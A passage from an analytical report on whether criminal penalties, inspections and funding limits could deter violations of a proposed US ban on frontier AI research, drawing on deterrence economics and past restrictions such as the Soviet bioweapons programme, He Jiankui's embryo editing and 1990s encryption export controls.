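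Suppose a researcher who earns $500,000 a year legally is offered $1.5 million for one year's work on a covert project, a gain of $1 million. If she goes to prison for 20 years, the maximum under the American bill, she loses $10 million in salary. If she would also pay $500,000 a year to stay free, the punishment costs her $20 million in total, and a 5 per cent chance of conviction is enough to cancel the gain. Becker pointed out that prison costs high earners more because they give up more income, so AI researchers should be easier to deter than most people.

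Suppose a company worth $100 billion expects a forbidden model to bring in $300 billion in profit. If a court dissolves the company after shareholders have received the profit, they lose $100 billion, so even certain punishment would not outweigh the gain. If the state also confiscates the profit, their loss rises to $400 billion, and the probability of conviction has to exceed 75 per cent to deter them. If the expected profit were only $30 billion and the state would confiscate that too, a probability of about 23 per cent would be enough.

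These figures are invented, but the result depends only on the ratio of gain to loss. A salaried employee gets a small share of the profit from a breakthrough but serves the whole prison sentence. A company's owners can collect most of the profit and lose no more than the company.

A company still needs people to do the work, and the American bill would imprison individuals as well as dissolve firms. Suppose the project needs 500 people, each with a one-in-three chance of conviction and $20 million to lose. The company would have to offer each of them about $6.7 million to make up for the risk. The total of $3.3 billion is around 1 per cent of the profit it hopes for, so the cost of hiring wouldn't stop it. But any of those 500 people could refuse the offer and report it, which might stop the project. Executives may also be wary even if the company expects to profit, because someone who already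 has $200 million gains little from another $200 million and has a lot to lose by going to prison.

### Certainty and severity

If people value every dollar equally, doubling the sentence deters them as much as doubling the chance of conviction. It is also much cheaper, because police and courts cost money, while writing a longer sentence into law costs almost nothing. Becker showed that the cheapest policy against such offenders is to convict very few people and punish them extremely harshly. He thought this helped explain the severe punishments of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England and America. A twenty-year sentence for AI research would have the same appeal for a government with few inspectors. But Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment seems excessive, so a longer sentence can lower the chance of conviction.

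Later evidence on crime suggests that the cheap policy works badly. In *Deterrence*, a chapter that restates his 2013 review of the field, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters far better than the severity of the punishment. He relies most on five studies, whose results vary considerably. In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail made people much more likely to pay overdue court fines. California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had two serious convictions with 25 years or more for a third. These people were arrested about 20 per cent less often than similar people who had narrowly avoided a second strike. But longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. In Florida, offending barely fell at 18, when young people move from juvenile courts to much harsher adult ones.

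Nagin interprets these results as showing diminishing returns, in which the first months in prison deter but extra years on an already long sentence add little or possibly nothing. Ordinary impatience would produce this pattern. A 20-year sentence is about 60 per cent worse than a 10-year one for someone who discounts the future by 5 per cent a year, but only 16 per cent worse for someone who discounts it by 20 per cent.

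Severe penalties may deter AI researchers more than they deter the people in these studies, though nobody has tested this. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US National Institute of Justice (NIJ) summary of Nagin's review, attributes the weak effect of severity partly to the fact that criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes. A laboratory with a legal department knows exactly what the penalties are. Becker's model also implies that people who dislike risk respond more to the size of a penalty than to its probability, and someone with a good salary and a family is more likely to dislike risk than a teenager who steals cars.

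More recent reviews are less confident that punishment deters much. In *Perceptual Deterrence*, the Yale psychologist Tom Tyler (2024) agrees that perceived certainty matters most but calls the effects weak. In one study he cites, differences in perceived risk explained about 5 per cent of the variation in drug use. He also reports the criminologist Raymond Paternoster's suggestion that risks below about 30 per cent have little or no effect on behaviour. If that holds for scientists, the 5 per cent risk that should have put off the researcher in the example would do little or nothing to deter her. She would have to believe that the authorities had roughly a 30 per cent chance of finding her.

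Perceived risk can also fade. Tyler describes a publicised crackdown that reduced drunk driving at first, but drivers then learned how small the risk of being caught really was and went back to their old habits. Laboratories might likewise be very cautious in the first year of a ban on AI research, then grow bolder once they saw how rarely inspectors found anything.

In *Getting Deterrence Right*, the criminologists Mears and Stafford (2025) doubt that researchers have measured deterrence properly. They object that most studies examine only the certainty of punishment, although every punishment also has some severity and comes after some delay. These three properties could multiply one another's effects, so a harsh sentence may have no effect when arrest is unlikely but a strong one when arrest is likely. Mears and Stafford conclude that it remains unclear under what conditions legal punishment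 deters crime. By their argument, a twenty-year sentence for breaking a ban on AI research could help deter violations but would not be enough alone, because its effect would depend on how good inspectors are at catching them.

### How companies respond

Corporate crime is a closer comparison, and the chance of detection there is substantial. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that the authorities and other watchdogs detect about a third of corporate frauds, and that about 10 per cent of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in any year. The estimates are based on the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. Andersen's former clients came under extra scrutiny, which exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The researchers compared these clients with other companies to estimate how much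 fraud normally goes unnoticed.

With confiscation and a one-in-three detection rate, the company in the example would still expect a large net gain from its $300 billion project but would drop the $30 billion one. The real detection rate for AI research could be higher or lower, since a huge training run is harder to hide than a false accounting entry, but a new algorithm is probably easier to hide.

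Detection is only part of p, because the government also has to be willing to punish. American prosecutors often settle with large companies. Lund and Sarin's *Corporate Crime and Punishment* found that repeat offenders are much larger than other offending companies but pay smaller fines relative to their market value and revenue. According to Public Citizen's *Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell to a Record Low*, about 70 per cent of the 4,946 corporations federally prosecuted between 1992 and 2021 had fewer than 50 employees, and about 6 per cent had 1,000 or more. These percentages don't prove favouritism by themselves, because small firms far outnumber large ones and Public Citizen campaigns for tougher enforcement. But Public Citizen also found that 15 per cent of the Justice Department's agreements with large corporations involved repeat offenders.

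*Profitable Misconduct* (2026) suggests one reason for the leniency is that heavy sanctions may hurt employees and other people who did nothing wrong. The usual example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed in 2002 around the time of its conviction for obstructing justice. Tens of thousands of people lost their jobs, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. The American bill's "corporate death penalty" would raise the same problem if hospitals, banks and perhaps the armed forces depended on a company's software. Executives at such a company might reasonably doubt that any administration would carry out the penalty. A court could instead order the sale of the lawful business, which would punish the owners without harming customers.

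Lund and Sarin conclude that fines alone are unlikely to deter companies enough, and recommend that enforcers also pursue guilty individuals and the executives who made the crimes possible. The prison terms in the American bill fit that advice, but regular inspection may matter as much. In *What Works?* (2016), Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues combined 58 studies of corporate crime to compare laws, punishments, regulation and mixtures of these. Among the single measures, only regulation had a significant effect on companies, and even that result was inconsistent. Mixed measures consistently deterred both companies and individuals. The researchers think it is promising to combine regular inspections with some cooperation and education for the industry. The kind of measure with the least evidence behind it is a law that relies mainly on a long maximum sentence.

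### When the harm exceeds any penalty

A fine can't take more than the offender has. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell made this limit part of his case for regulating some dangerous activities in advance instead of relying on lawsuits after an accident. Suppose a project has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, an expected harm of $100 billion. A company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected penalty is at most $1 billion. It has no financial reason to spend more than $1 billion on prevention, although eliminating the risk would be worth up to $100 billion to society.

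Shavell also recognised that companies often know more about their own risks than regulators do, which favours liability after the fact. This is certainly true of AI laboratories. But this knowledge doesn't help much when the possible damage exceeds everything the company owns, because the company won't have to pay for the rest.

Prison allows harsher punishment of individuals, but there is still a maximum. Once someone faces it, the law can't threaten them with anything worse. Similarly, a laboratory that crossed the legal limit by accident and expected to be dissolved might finish the model instead of confessing. Legislators usually deal with this problem by matching penalties to the severity of the offense and treating people who report themselves more leniently. The American bill would need generous terms of this kind, because the authorities would most want to hear from the laboratories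 that had gone furthest.

Irreversible harm is a more basic problem. The usual reason to punish an irreversible crime is to discourage the next offender. That reason disappears after extinction, when, as Hernández noted, nobody would be left to enforce the law. If the makers of a superintelligence kept control of it, they might be too powerful to arrest. In either case, f is close to zero after success, and people planning the offence would know that.

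The threat can still work if researchers and companies expect the authorities to find them before they finish. Suppose inspectors have a 5 per cent chance of discovering a project in any given month. They would have about a 46 per cent chance of stopping a year-long project, but only a 14 per cent chance of stopping a three-month one. Faster research therefore weakens deterrence even if penalties and inspections stay the same. It also makes the American bill's penalties for attempts more important.

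A ban most needs to deter the people who don't believe that the AI they want to build is dangerous. A researcher who believes a system would kill her will stay away from it without the threat of prison, but one who believes it would be safe and hugely profitable has a strong reason to build it, and may expect the public to forgive her once it works.

### Money, reputation and respect for the law

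A ban could also reduce research without anyone going to prison. A frontier laboratory needs outside money, and pension funds and banks rarely finance openly criminal projects. American and British courts generally refuse to enforce agreements to commit a crime, so an investor in a banned project couldn't sue for a share of the profits, nor an employee for promised stock. Insurers usually won't cover deliberate crimes either. A covert project would have to find people it could trust who were willing to work without enforceable contracts.

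Recruitment would suffer, even among people who would never face trial. Students choose fields partly by the careers available, and few would spend years learning skills they could use only illegally. Becker's model suggests that governments could speed this up by paying for lawful work. If the researcher in the example could earn $750,000 a year legally, her gain from the covert project would fall to $750,000 and her loss from 20 years in prison would rise to $25 million. A 3 per cent risk of conviction would then deter her, instead of 5 per cent. Tyler reports that rewards tend to influence people in workplaces more than sanctions do, though legal systems almost never pay anyone to obey.

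Nagin notes that offenders may also suffer far more from the disapproval of friends and family and the loss of social and economic standing than from the formal sentence. An arrest can bring both even if the sentence is light, which may be one reason why certainty deters better than severity. But stigma depends on the community. When the American government restricted the export of encryption in the 1990s, some programmers wore T-shirts printed with restricted code. An AI researcher whose colleagues thought the ban was foolish might gain standing by defying it.

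Many people also obey laws because they think they should. According to Tyler, belief in an authority's legitimacy influences compliance more than fear of punishment does. That belief depends heavily on whether people think the authority makes and applies its rules fairly. He says an authority seems fairer when it lets people be heard, uses neutral and open procedures, explains its decisions and treats people with respect. A ban would therefore seem less fair if its list of forbidden topics changed without explanation. It would seem fairer if researchers got a hearing and quick answers when they were unsure whether a project was allowed, and they would also be more willing to report violations.

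Penalties can undermine this sense of duty. Tyler cites *A Fine Is a Price*, a study in which Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness increased, apparently because parents now saw the extra time as a service they could buy. A fine that an AI company could easily afford might have the same effect. People are less likely to see prison as a price, and Tyler says that fair procedures may let authorities use force without losing legitimacy.

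In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher (2026) expects criminalisation, stigma and shrinking investment together to reduce effort on frontier research to about 1–10 per cent of its previous level. Scher, a MIRI researcher who also led the draft agreement, calls this an informal estimate, "speculative and sensitive to the credibility of enforcement". He doesn't derive it from data, and suitable data may not exist. The estimate also assumes an international agreement, so it is little guide to what a ban in one country would achieve.

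The number measures effort, and progress would probably fall by less. Researchers often duplicate one another's work, so losing half of them doesn't halve the discoveries. If, for illustration, discoveries grew with the square root of effort, then 1 per cent of the effort would still produce 10 per cent of the discoveries, and 10 per cent would produce about 32 per cent. But progress could also fall by more than effort. Frontier research needs large teams and large experiments, and a few hundred scattered people without either might achieve almost nothing. Scher adds that AI systems, which are easy to copy, may soon do much of the research themselves. The threat of prison can deter only the people who run them.

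### One violator among thousands

Becker asked "how many offenses should be permitted" because catching every offender would cost more than the remaining crimes do. Tolerating some offenses is sensible for burglary, but critics of a research ban argue that superintelligence is different, because one violation might be enough to cause the disaster the ban is meant to prevent.

The threat of punishment seems unlikely to deter every researcher. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier AI. Suppose there are 10,000, and each has a 0.0001 probability of breaking the law. The chance that all of them obey is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one violation is about 63 per cent. If 0.0001 is the probability for each year, a violation within ten years is almost certain. Reducing the 63 per cent to 1 per cent would require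 each person to be about a hundred times less likely to break the law, which no criminal law has achieved.

But one violation would not necessarily be a disaster. Today's leading models come from organisations with large staffs and enormous computing budgets. Scher expects academics and other researchers with few resources to make progress, "if at all", slowly, with contributions from many people, or through an entirely new approach to AI. They would also struggle to know whether they had succeeded, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones.

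Under the same assumptions, a dangerous project is much less likely to go ahead if it needs several people. The chance that at least two of the 10,000 break the law is about 26 per cent, falling to 0.4 per cent for at least five and roughly one in nine million for at least ten. These figures assume that people decide independently, which is unrealistic because someone who wants to break the law can recruit those most likely to agree. Recruiting is still risky, though, because any colleague they approach could report them.

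Large organisations are more worrying because a single one could do something decisive. Suppose 20 organisations could build a superintelligence, and each has a 1 per cent chance of trying in any year. The chance that at least one tries is about 18 per cent in the first year and 87 per cent over ten years. If better enforcement reduced each organisation's yearly chance to 0.1 per cent, the ten-year figure would fall to 18 per cent. That would be a large improvement, but the risk would still be alarming if an attempt was likely to succeed. However, inspectors would have only 20 organisations to watch.

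A lone violator could matter more in two situations. In the first, the person publishes an efficient training method that somebody with thousands of chips then uses. The effect of this small violation would depend on whether the ban held for everyone else. In the second, AI systems can do the work of a research team, so a person with enough chips and a capable model would no longer need to recruit colleagues who might talk. The reassuring figures for five or ten conspirators would then stop applying, and the 63 per cent figure would apply again. The single-violator argument is therefore too strong for AI research as humans do it now, but it becomes more accurate as more of the research is automated.

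### Emigration and people whom no penalty deters

In Becker's model, people compare an offence with their best lawful alternative, and under a national ban one lawful alternative is to do the same work in a country without a ban. Suppose a researcher can earn $1 million more by continuing her work abroad, and moving would cost her the equivalent of $300,000. She will move even if the police at home catch every offender, because her work is legal abroad. Longer prison sentences at home don't change her decision and might persuade her to leave sooner.

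Companies are less mobile than researchers. They can open a foreign office in weeks, but a large data centre needs a site, a power supply and chips that the United States may refuse to export. MeriTalk reports that the American bill would direct the government to use export controls, international agreements and coordination with allies to prevent superintelligence from being developed elsewhere. These measures would limit the equipment available to researchers who moved abroad, but not the knowledge they took with them.

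Congress could also make the ban apply to Americans abroad, as it does with foreign bribery. There is some evidence that such rules work on engineers. In October 2022 the United States required its citizens and permanent residents to obtain a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China, and several suppliers quickly withdrew American staff from Chinese factories. Those engineers had homes, savings and passports they wanted to keep. American laboratories also employ many foreign citizens, who would have less to fear if they returned to their own countries. A country that refused to ban the work could offer researchers visas, high salaries and protection from extradition. Only an agreement that covered most countries with the necessary chips would close off this option.

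A few people might ignore any penalty. Some believe that superintelligence would end disease and poverty, and might accept prison for the chance to bring it about sooner. Others might think that a hostile government was about to build it and that they had to do so first. The closest research Tyler reviews is on terrorists, who don't usually seem to be motivated mainly by costs and benefits, and against whom traditional deterrence has not been effective. He admits the evidence is thin. The comparison is also imperfect, since most AI researchers want to make something useful and hurt nobody. But some could share terrorists' conviction that the cause matters more than their own future.

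Imprisoning such people would at least stop them from working. Tyler cites an estimate that locking up criminals lowers the general crime rate by only about 6 per cent, because when the police arrest a drug dealer, another one usually takes over. Far fewer people can advance frontier AI than can sell drugs, so a covert project that lost its best researcher might take a long time to replace her. But the police would have to find her before she finished or published her work.

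## What happened when governments restricted other kinds of research?

The closest evidence we have on how well a ban on AI research would work is the record of earlier restrictions on research. Five cases since the 1970s are especially relevant: a treaty, a criminal prosecution, pauses by scientists and funders, a limit on public money, and a set of export controls. Five cases are too few to establish a general rule, but in each one we can trace who got around the restriction and how others found out.

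### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling or transferring germs and toxins as weapons. Britain's draft had also banned research for that purpose and provided for verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

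The Soviet Union signed the treaty while it was expanding a weapons programme that dated from the 1920s. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) places the decision to expand between 1969 and 1971. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an officially civilian network of institutes whose scientists used genetic engineering to make existing germs deadlier or harder to treat. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Biopreparat had 25,000 to 32,000 people in 20 to 30 laboratories, including 1,000 to 2,000 experts on deadly pathogens. In *Biohazard*, Alibek, who was Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, counts more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan.

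Western governments missed most of this. American intelligence on the programme in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a 2012 book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a violation, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and nobody outside the country had the right to inspect the plant.

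Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad institute, provided proof when he defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme ten times as large as British and American agencies had estimated. Zilinskas recounts that the two governments confronted Moscow privately in 1990, and that the public learned Pasechnik's name only when a British newspaper published it in 1994. By then Alibek had also defected. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and promised to dismiss the generals in charge, but he never did. Russian officials have since returned to denying that an offensive programme existed.

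The Soviet case weakens the argument that a covert project with 500 staff is fragile because any of them might report it. Even if the Soviet programme averaged only 10,000 people, they worked 170,000 person-years between 1972 and 1989 before one of them told the West. Most of them knew little. At Vector, a virus institute with a staff of about 4,200, roughly 30 people had the clearance to know that the work was offensive. The rest were told it was civilian or defensive. According to Zilinskas, the KGB had also told every former weapons scientist he and Leitenberg interviewed that the Americans were doing the same. Scientists in a state's covert AI project might likewise be unable to change jobs, hire a lawyer or call a newspaper, as employees of an American AI company can.

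Part of the demand for the programme came from scientists. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted Soviet biology to catch up with the West, and several scientists told the two historians that he used weapons merely to get money and influence. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten drugs but would fully support one weapon, though Zilinskas says the quotation may be apocryphal. Soviet officials' distrust of President Nixon's 1969 decision to end the American programme helped his case. The United States had worsened that distrust with a disinformation campaign falsely implying that it kept a secret programme. Scientists who wanted to continue restricted AI research could likewise tell their government that a rival was secretly continuing its own, and the claim would be just as hard to disprove without inspections.

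The treaty may still have slowed the Soviet Union a little, since secrecy is expensive. The Soviet military stockpiled only older, unmodified germs, and the engineered ones weren't ready until around 1990. But genetic engineering was also new and difficult, so the delay is weak evidence that the treaty had an effect.

### Gene-edited children

A child born from an embryo with edited DNA carries the change in every cell and can pass it on. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports that 70 countries prohibit by law starting a pregnancy with such an embryo. In 2018, China's rule was in government guidelines from 2003, which let scientists study embryos for up to 14 days but not implant edited ones. The guidelines set no specific penalty, and hospital ethics committees were supposed to check compliance.

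He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, got past that check with forged approval papers. He used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on embryos from couples in which the father had HIV, hoping to make the children resistant to the virus. Twin girls were born in 2018, and another couple later had a third child. Several American scientists had heard about his plans but did not alert the authorities. The experiment became public in November 2018, when a journalist found it in a register of clinical trials. By then He Jiankui had already recorded videos to announce it, and days later he presented it at a conference in Hong Kong. Violators who want scientific fame are easy to catch because they publicize their work, which an AI company that wanted only profit would have no such reason to do.

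In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui, the scientist who created the first gene-edited babies, to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China then made implanting edited embryos a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. Nobody has confirmed another birth from an edited embryo. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, announced in 2019 that he wanted to try, but Russia's health ministry called the idea premature and he did not go ahead. The threat of punishment may have helped prevent more births, but the technique was also unsafe, and most couples can avoid passing on a genetic disease by screening their embryos instead.

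He Jiankui's punishment did not end his career. By early 2026 he was editing genes in mice at a Beijing laboratory, according to Avaz's *Kineski "doktor Frankenštajn" vjeruje da su ljudi sada spremni*. The authorities have kept his passport, but he says a state-funded medical academy has offered him a job. Benjamin Hurlbut, an Arizona academic who has known him for years, thinks China now sees him as a potential asset. A government competing with others in a technology has a reason to forgive people who are good at it, and AI researchers would know that.

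The technical obstacle is also shrinking. The original CRISPR method cuts both strands of the DNA, and in embryos this has caused large unintended changes, possibly including the loss of whole chromosomes. Hunt reports on two new studies that edited very early human embryos much more precisely with base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA. Amander Clark, a biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought six years earlier that editing embryos was a non-starter, but she now thinks it could become possible as a treatment. The ban allows laboratory research and forbids only the last step, so lawful work keeps making that step easier and more attractive. Small AI experiments below a FLOP limit would likewise make a forbidden training run easier and more attractive.

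### Pauses by scientists and funders

In July 1974 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, and ten colleagues published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and cause cancer. The request had no legal force, and nobody inspected laboratories to see whether they complied. About 150 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to replace the pause with safety precautions graded by risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made similar precautions a condition of its grants in 1976.

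No one is known to have violated the seven-month pause. Conditions were unusually favourable. Few laboratories had the technique, most of them depended on public grants, and the scientists who asked for the pause were leaders of the field whose own work it would delay. Everyone also expected to resume soon.

Compliance slipped once a valuable product was in sight. In early 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The public learned of it that September from the journal *Science*. NIH began to relax its rules soon afterwards because the feared accidents hadn't happened. Soviet weapons institutes were secretly adopting the same methods while Western biologists debated precautions.

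In gain-of-function research, scientists alter a germ so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease, usually to learn how a pandemic might start. In October 2014, after experiments that made bird flu spread between ferrets, the US government stopped paying for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS. It could only ask privately funded scientists to stop. The pause halted 21 projects, though NIH later exempted ten of them. A review system replaced the pause in December 2017.

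Officials relied mainly on what grant holders told them. In 2016 NIH let EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, continue funding work on hybrid bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. EcoHealth had to stop and report if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as its parent virus. This condition was precise and measurable, but the only people in a position to notice a breach risked losing the grant. In one experiment, mice infected with a hybrid became sicker than mice infected with the original virus. NIH told Congress in 2021 that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. In January 2025 the health department barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

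An executive order of May 2025 called for stricter rules, and the government published them in July 2026. They deny federal money to research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" certain dangerous results, such as evading vaccines, if the consequences for society could be serious. Institutions have to assess all their life sciences research against this test, including work that nobody had thought risky. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) explains that the rules replace a mainly list-based system with one that can cover any biological agent. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and eligibility for up to five years.

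Officials can apply this test without proving what a researcher intended. Like Britain's rule against tax avoidance, it can be vague because the usual penalty is financial. Wain-Hobson, a virologist sympathetic to the policy, welcomes this flexibility in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), arguing that no list could anticipate everything. He also notes that purely computational work remains allowed unless it involves a foreign "entity of concern" or leads to an actual germ. An AI ban could not exempt computational work, since all AI research is computational. Any funding rule also has much less influence over people who don't need the funding, and frontier AI companies raise their money from investors.

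### American limits on stem cell funding

Human embryonic stem cells can turn into almost any kind of cell, but scientists usually destroy an embryo to obtain them. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research only on cell lines that already existed. Laboratories could still create and study new lines with private money. Furman, Murray and Stern point out in *Growing Stem Cells* that the policy also "enabled the first U.S. federal funding" for the field, so in one respect it loosened the rules.

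Universities enforced the rule through their accounts. Scientists could not use equipment bought with federal grants on a forbidden cell line, so some had to set up a second laboratory with separate staff and supplies. Fred Gage, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his work in the field because of the time and resources this took. Few people had reason to break the rule, because they could legally avoid it by using a separate laboratory.

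*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012), the final version of the economists' study, measured the policy's effect by using citations to track where researchers were building on earlier discoveries. Its method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a restricted group with the change in a similar unrestricted group. Suppose that American papers in an unrestricted field doubled from 100 to 200 a year, while American stem cell papers rose only from 100 to 125. If the two fields would otherwise have grown alike, the policy prevented 75 of the expected 200 stem cell papers, or 37.5 per cent.

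Those numbers are invented, but the real ones were similar. According to ITIF (2012), an American think tank, American output fell 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level. The shortfall was concentrated in the first two years or so. American research recovered after 2003. Furman and colleagues found that scientists at elite universities and those with foreign partners drove the recovery, and concluded that researchers respond strategically to limits on funding.

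So a mild rule, with no criminal penalty and a legal alternative, substantially held back a promising field for a short time. A ban with prison terms might do much more. But the study measured American papers, and some of the work may have moved to other countries. The Scientist's opinion article *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argues that the restriction also increased funding worldwide by mobilising states, companies and philanthropists. California's voters alone approved $3 billion in 2004. In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka found a way to turn ordinary mouse cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells, which made embryos unnecessary for much of the research. President Obama lifted the limits in 2009.

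### Export controls on encryption

The encryption rules that Daniel Bernstein challenged in court required a licence to send strong encryption abroad, because the government wanted to keep reading foreign messages. They did not forbid anyone to invent or use it in the United States. For most of the 1990s, companies could easily export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found such a key in eight days by trying possibilities on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. A 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many values, far too many to search.

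Officials could check a company's products and shipments, but people had begun distributing software over the internet. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free program called PGP that gave ordinary people strong encryption. A friend posted it on American sites, and people abroad soon had copies. The program spread publicly, so officials could easily detect it. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which anyone could legally export and scan.

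Foreign companies also supplied encryption that American companies could not export. A 1999 survey at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American software companies complained that they were losing sales, and in January 2000 the government allowed the export of most retail products after a single review. The controls probably delayed strong encryption in everyday software by some years. They also left many websites vulnerable. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick these sites into using the weak 1990s keys, because programmers had never removed support for them.

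Secrecy had already failed to contain the underlying mathematics. James Ellis and Clifford Cocks, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out public-key encryption between 1970 and 1973. The agency kept their work secret until 1997, but American academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977, so its lead lasted only about four to six years. A company or state that hid an efficient way to train AI models might keep its lead no longer than GCHQ did, because many researchers are looking for such methods.

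### How AI compares

The pauses on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function work differ enough to need separate rows in the table. The entries are rough judgements about each field at the time of the restriction.

| Research | Commercial value | People able to do it | Equipment | Visibility of the result | Does one success end the matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | None, but military value in Soviet eyes | Thousands, mostly in state institutes | Fermenters, secure laboratories, test sites | Low, unless someone leaks or an accident happens | No |
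| Gene-edited children | Small so far | Many geneticists working with fertility doctors | A fertility clinic and an ordinary laboratory | Low if the parents and doctors keep quiet | No |
| Recombinant DNA | Small in 1974, large soon after | Few in 1974 | An ordinary biology laboratory | High, through publication | No, unless a dangerous organism escaped |
| Gain-of-function research | Small | A small number of specialists | High-containment laboratories | High, through publication | Possibly, if an accident started a pandemic |
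| Embryonic stem cells | Large, but distant | Hundreds of laboratories | An ordinary laboratory and donated embryos | High, through publication | No |
| Strong encryption | Large | Thousands of programmers | A personal computer | High once released | Yes, for containment, since nobody can recall a copy |
| Frontier AI | Very large | Thousands or tens of thousands | Thousands of chips for training, far fewer for new methods | High for a released model, low for one used internally | Yes, if superintelligence is as dangerous as supporters of a ban believe |

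Encryption is the closest precedent for AI's commercial value and for how easily its methods spread. A training algorithm, like PGP, has to be released only once to spread. But encryption did not threaten a catastrophe, and American officials could accept the failure of their restrictions. The Soviet weapons programme is a better comparison for secrecy, since a state could train a model, use it internally and never publish anything.

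### Have restrictions on research worked?

Supporters of an AI ban can point to a fairly good record. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons for over eighty years and argues that a similar delay before superintelligence might be long enough. Of the five cases, embryo editing best supports their view. Thousands of scientists could have tried it, but only one is known to have produced children from edited embryos. The 1974 pause held without any penalties, and the gain-of-function pause stopped at least some federally funded projects for three years.

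The less encouraging explanation is that these restrictions held because hardly anyone stood to gain by breaking them. Nobody could sell a more contagious flu virus, and a clinic that offered unsafe gene editing would have attracted few customers. Restrictions held up much worse where the rewards were larger. Companies and programmers undermined the encryption controls within a decade, stem cell researchers found other funding within a few years, and a team in the race for insulin broke the recombinant DNA rules within a year of their publication. The Soviet Union broke the weapons treaty from the start because its generals expected to gain an advantage.

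This second explanation fits all five cases better, but it is partly circular. The main evidence that biological weapons looked valuable to Soviet leaders is that they built them. American leaders knew much of the same science but gave the weapons up, partly because they saw little military use for them. So the size of the gain depended on what people believed, and beliefs can change. *If Anyone Builds It* relies on this when it argues that no leader who understood superintelligence would want to build it, because it would kill its makers along with everyone else, and that a strong coalition could restrain a leader who disagreed.

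The Soviet biological weapons programme counts against the hope that governments will give up a technology because it endangers their own countries. Its scientists turned smallpox and plague into weapons even though both diseases can spread back to the country that uses them. Vaccination protected almost the whole Soviet population against smallpox, which made the risk look manageable. AI developers who trust their own safety methods could reason the same way, even if they agree that a rival's superintelligence would be a disaster.

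The good record may also look better than it is, because anyone who broke a rule and kept quiet would be missing from it. Historians know about He Jiankui because he sought attention, about PGP because people posted it openly, and about Biopreparat because Pasechnik defected. Hidden violations matter more for AI than for gene editing, where a few would do limited harm, because supporters of an AI ban fear that a single success would be fatal.

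Restrictions on frontier AI would be easier to enforce in one respect, because a large training run needs thousands of chips. Phil Zimmermann needed only a personal computer to write PGP, and He Jiankui needed only an ordinary laboratory to edit embryos. But to enforce a ban on sharing better algorithms, inspectors would have to stop files from crossing borders, as American officials tried to do with PGP.

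## How does a technical guarantee differ from a legal threat?

The encryption rules made it illegal to send PGP abroad, but any computer that held a copy could still send one. A legal threat leaves the forbidden act possible and only adds the risk of punishment. A technical guarantee blocks or exposes the act even if the person doesn't fear prison, as long as its assumptions hold. To enforce a limit on training runs, a government could threaten to prosecute any company that exceeds it. It could also require chips that stop working together at the limit or keep a record nobody can alter.

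### Punishment and denial

Military strategists drew a similar distinction during the Cold War. Around 1960 the American political scientist Glenn Snyder separated deterrence by punishment, which threatens an attacker with retaliation, from deterrence by denial, which relies on forces strong enough to stop the attacker from taking territory. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, compares the two with a formula from another political scientist, Alexander George. Deterrence is likely to succeed when the attacker believes that

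p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

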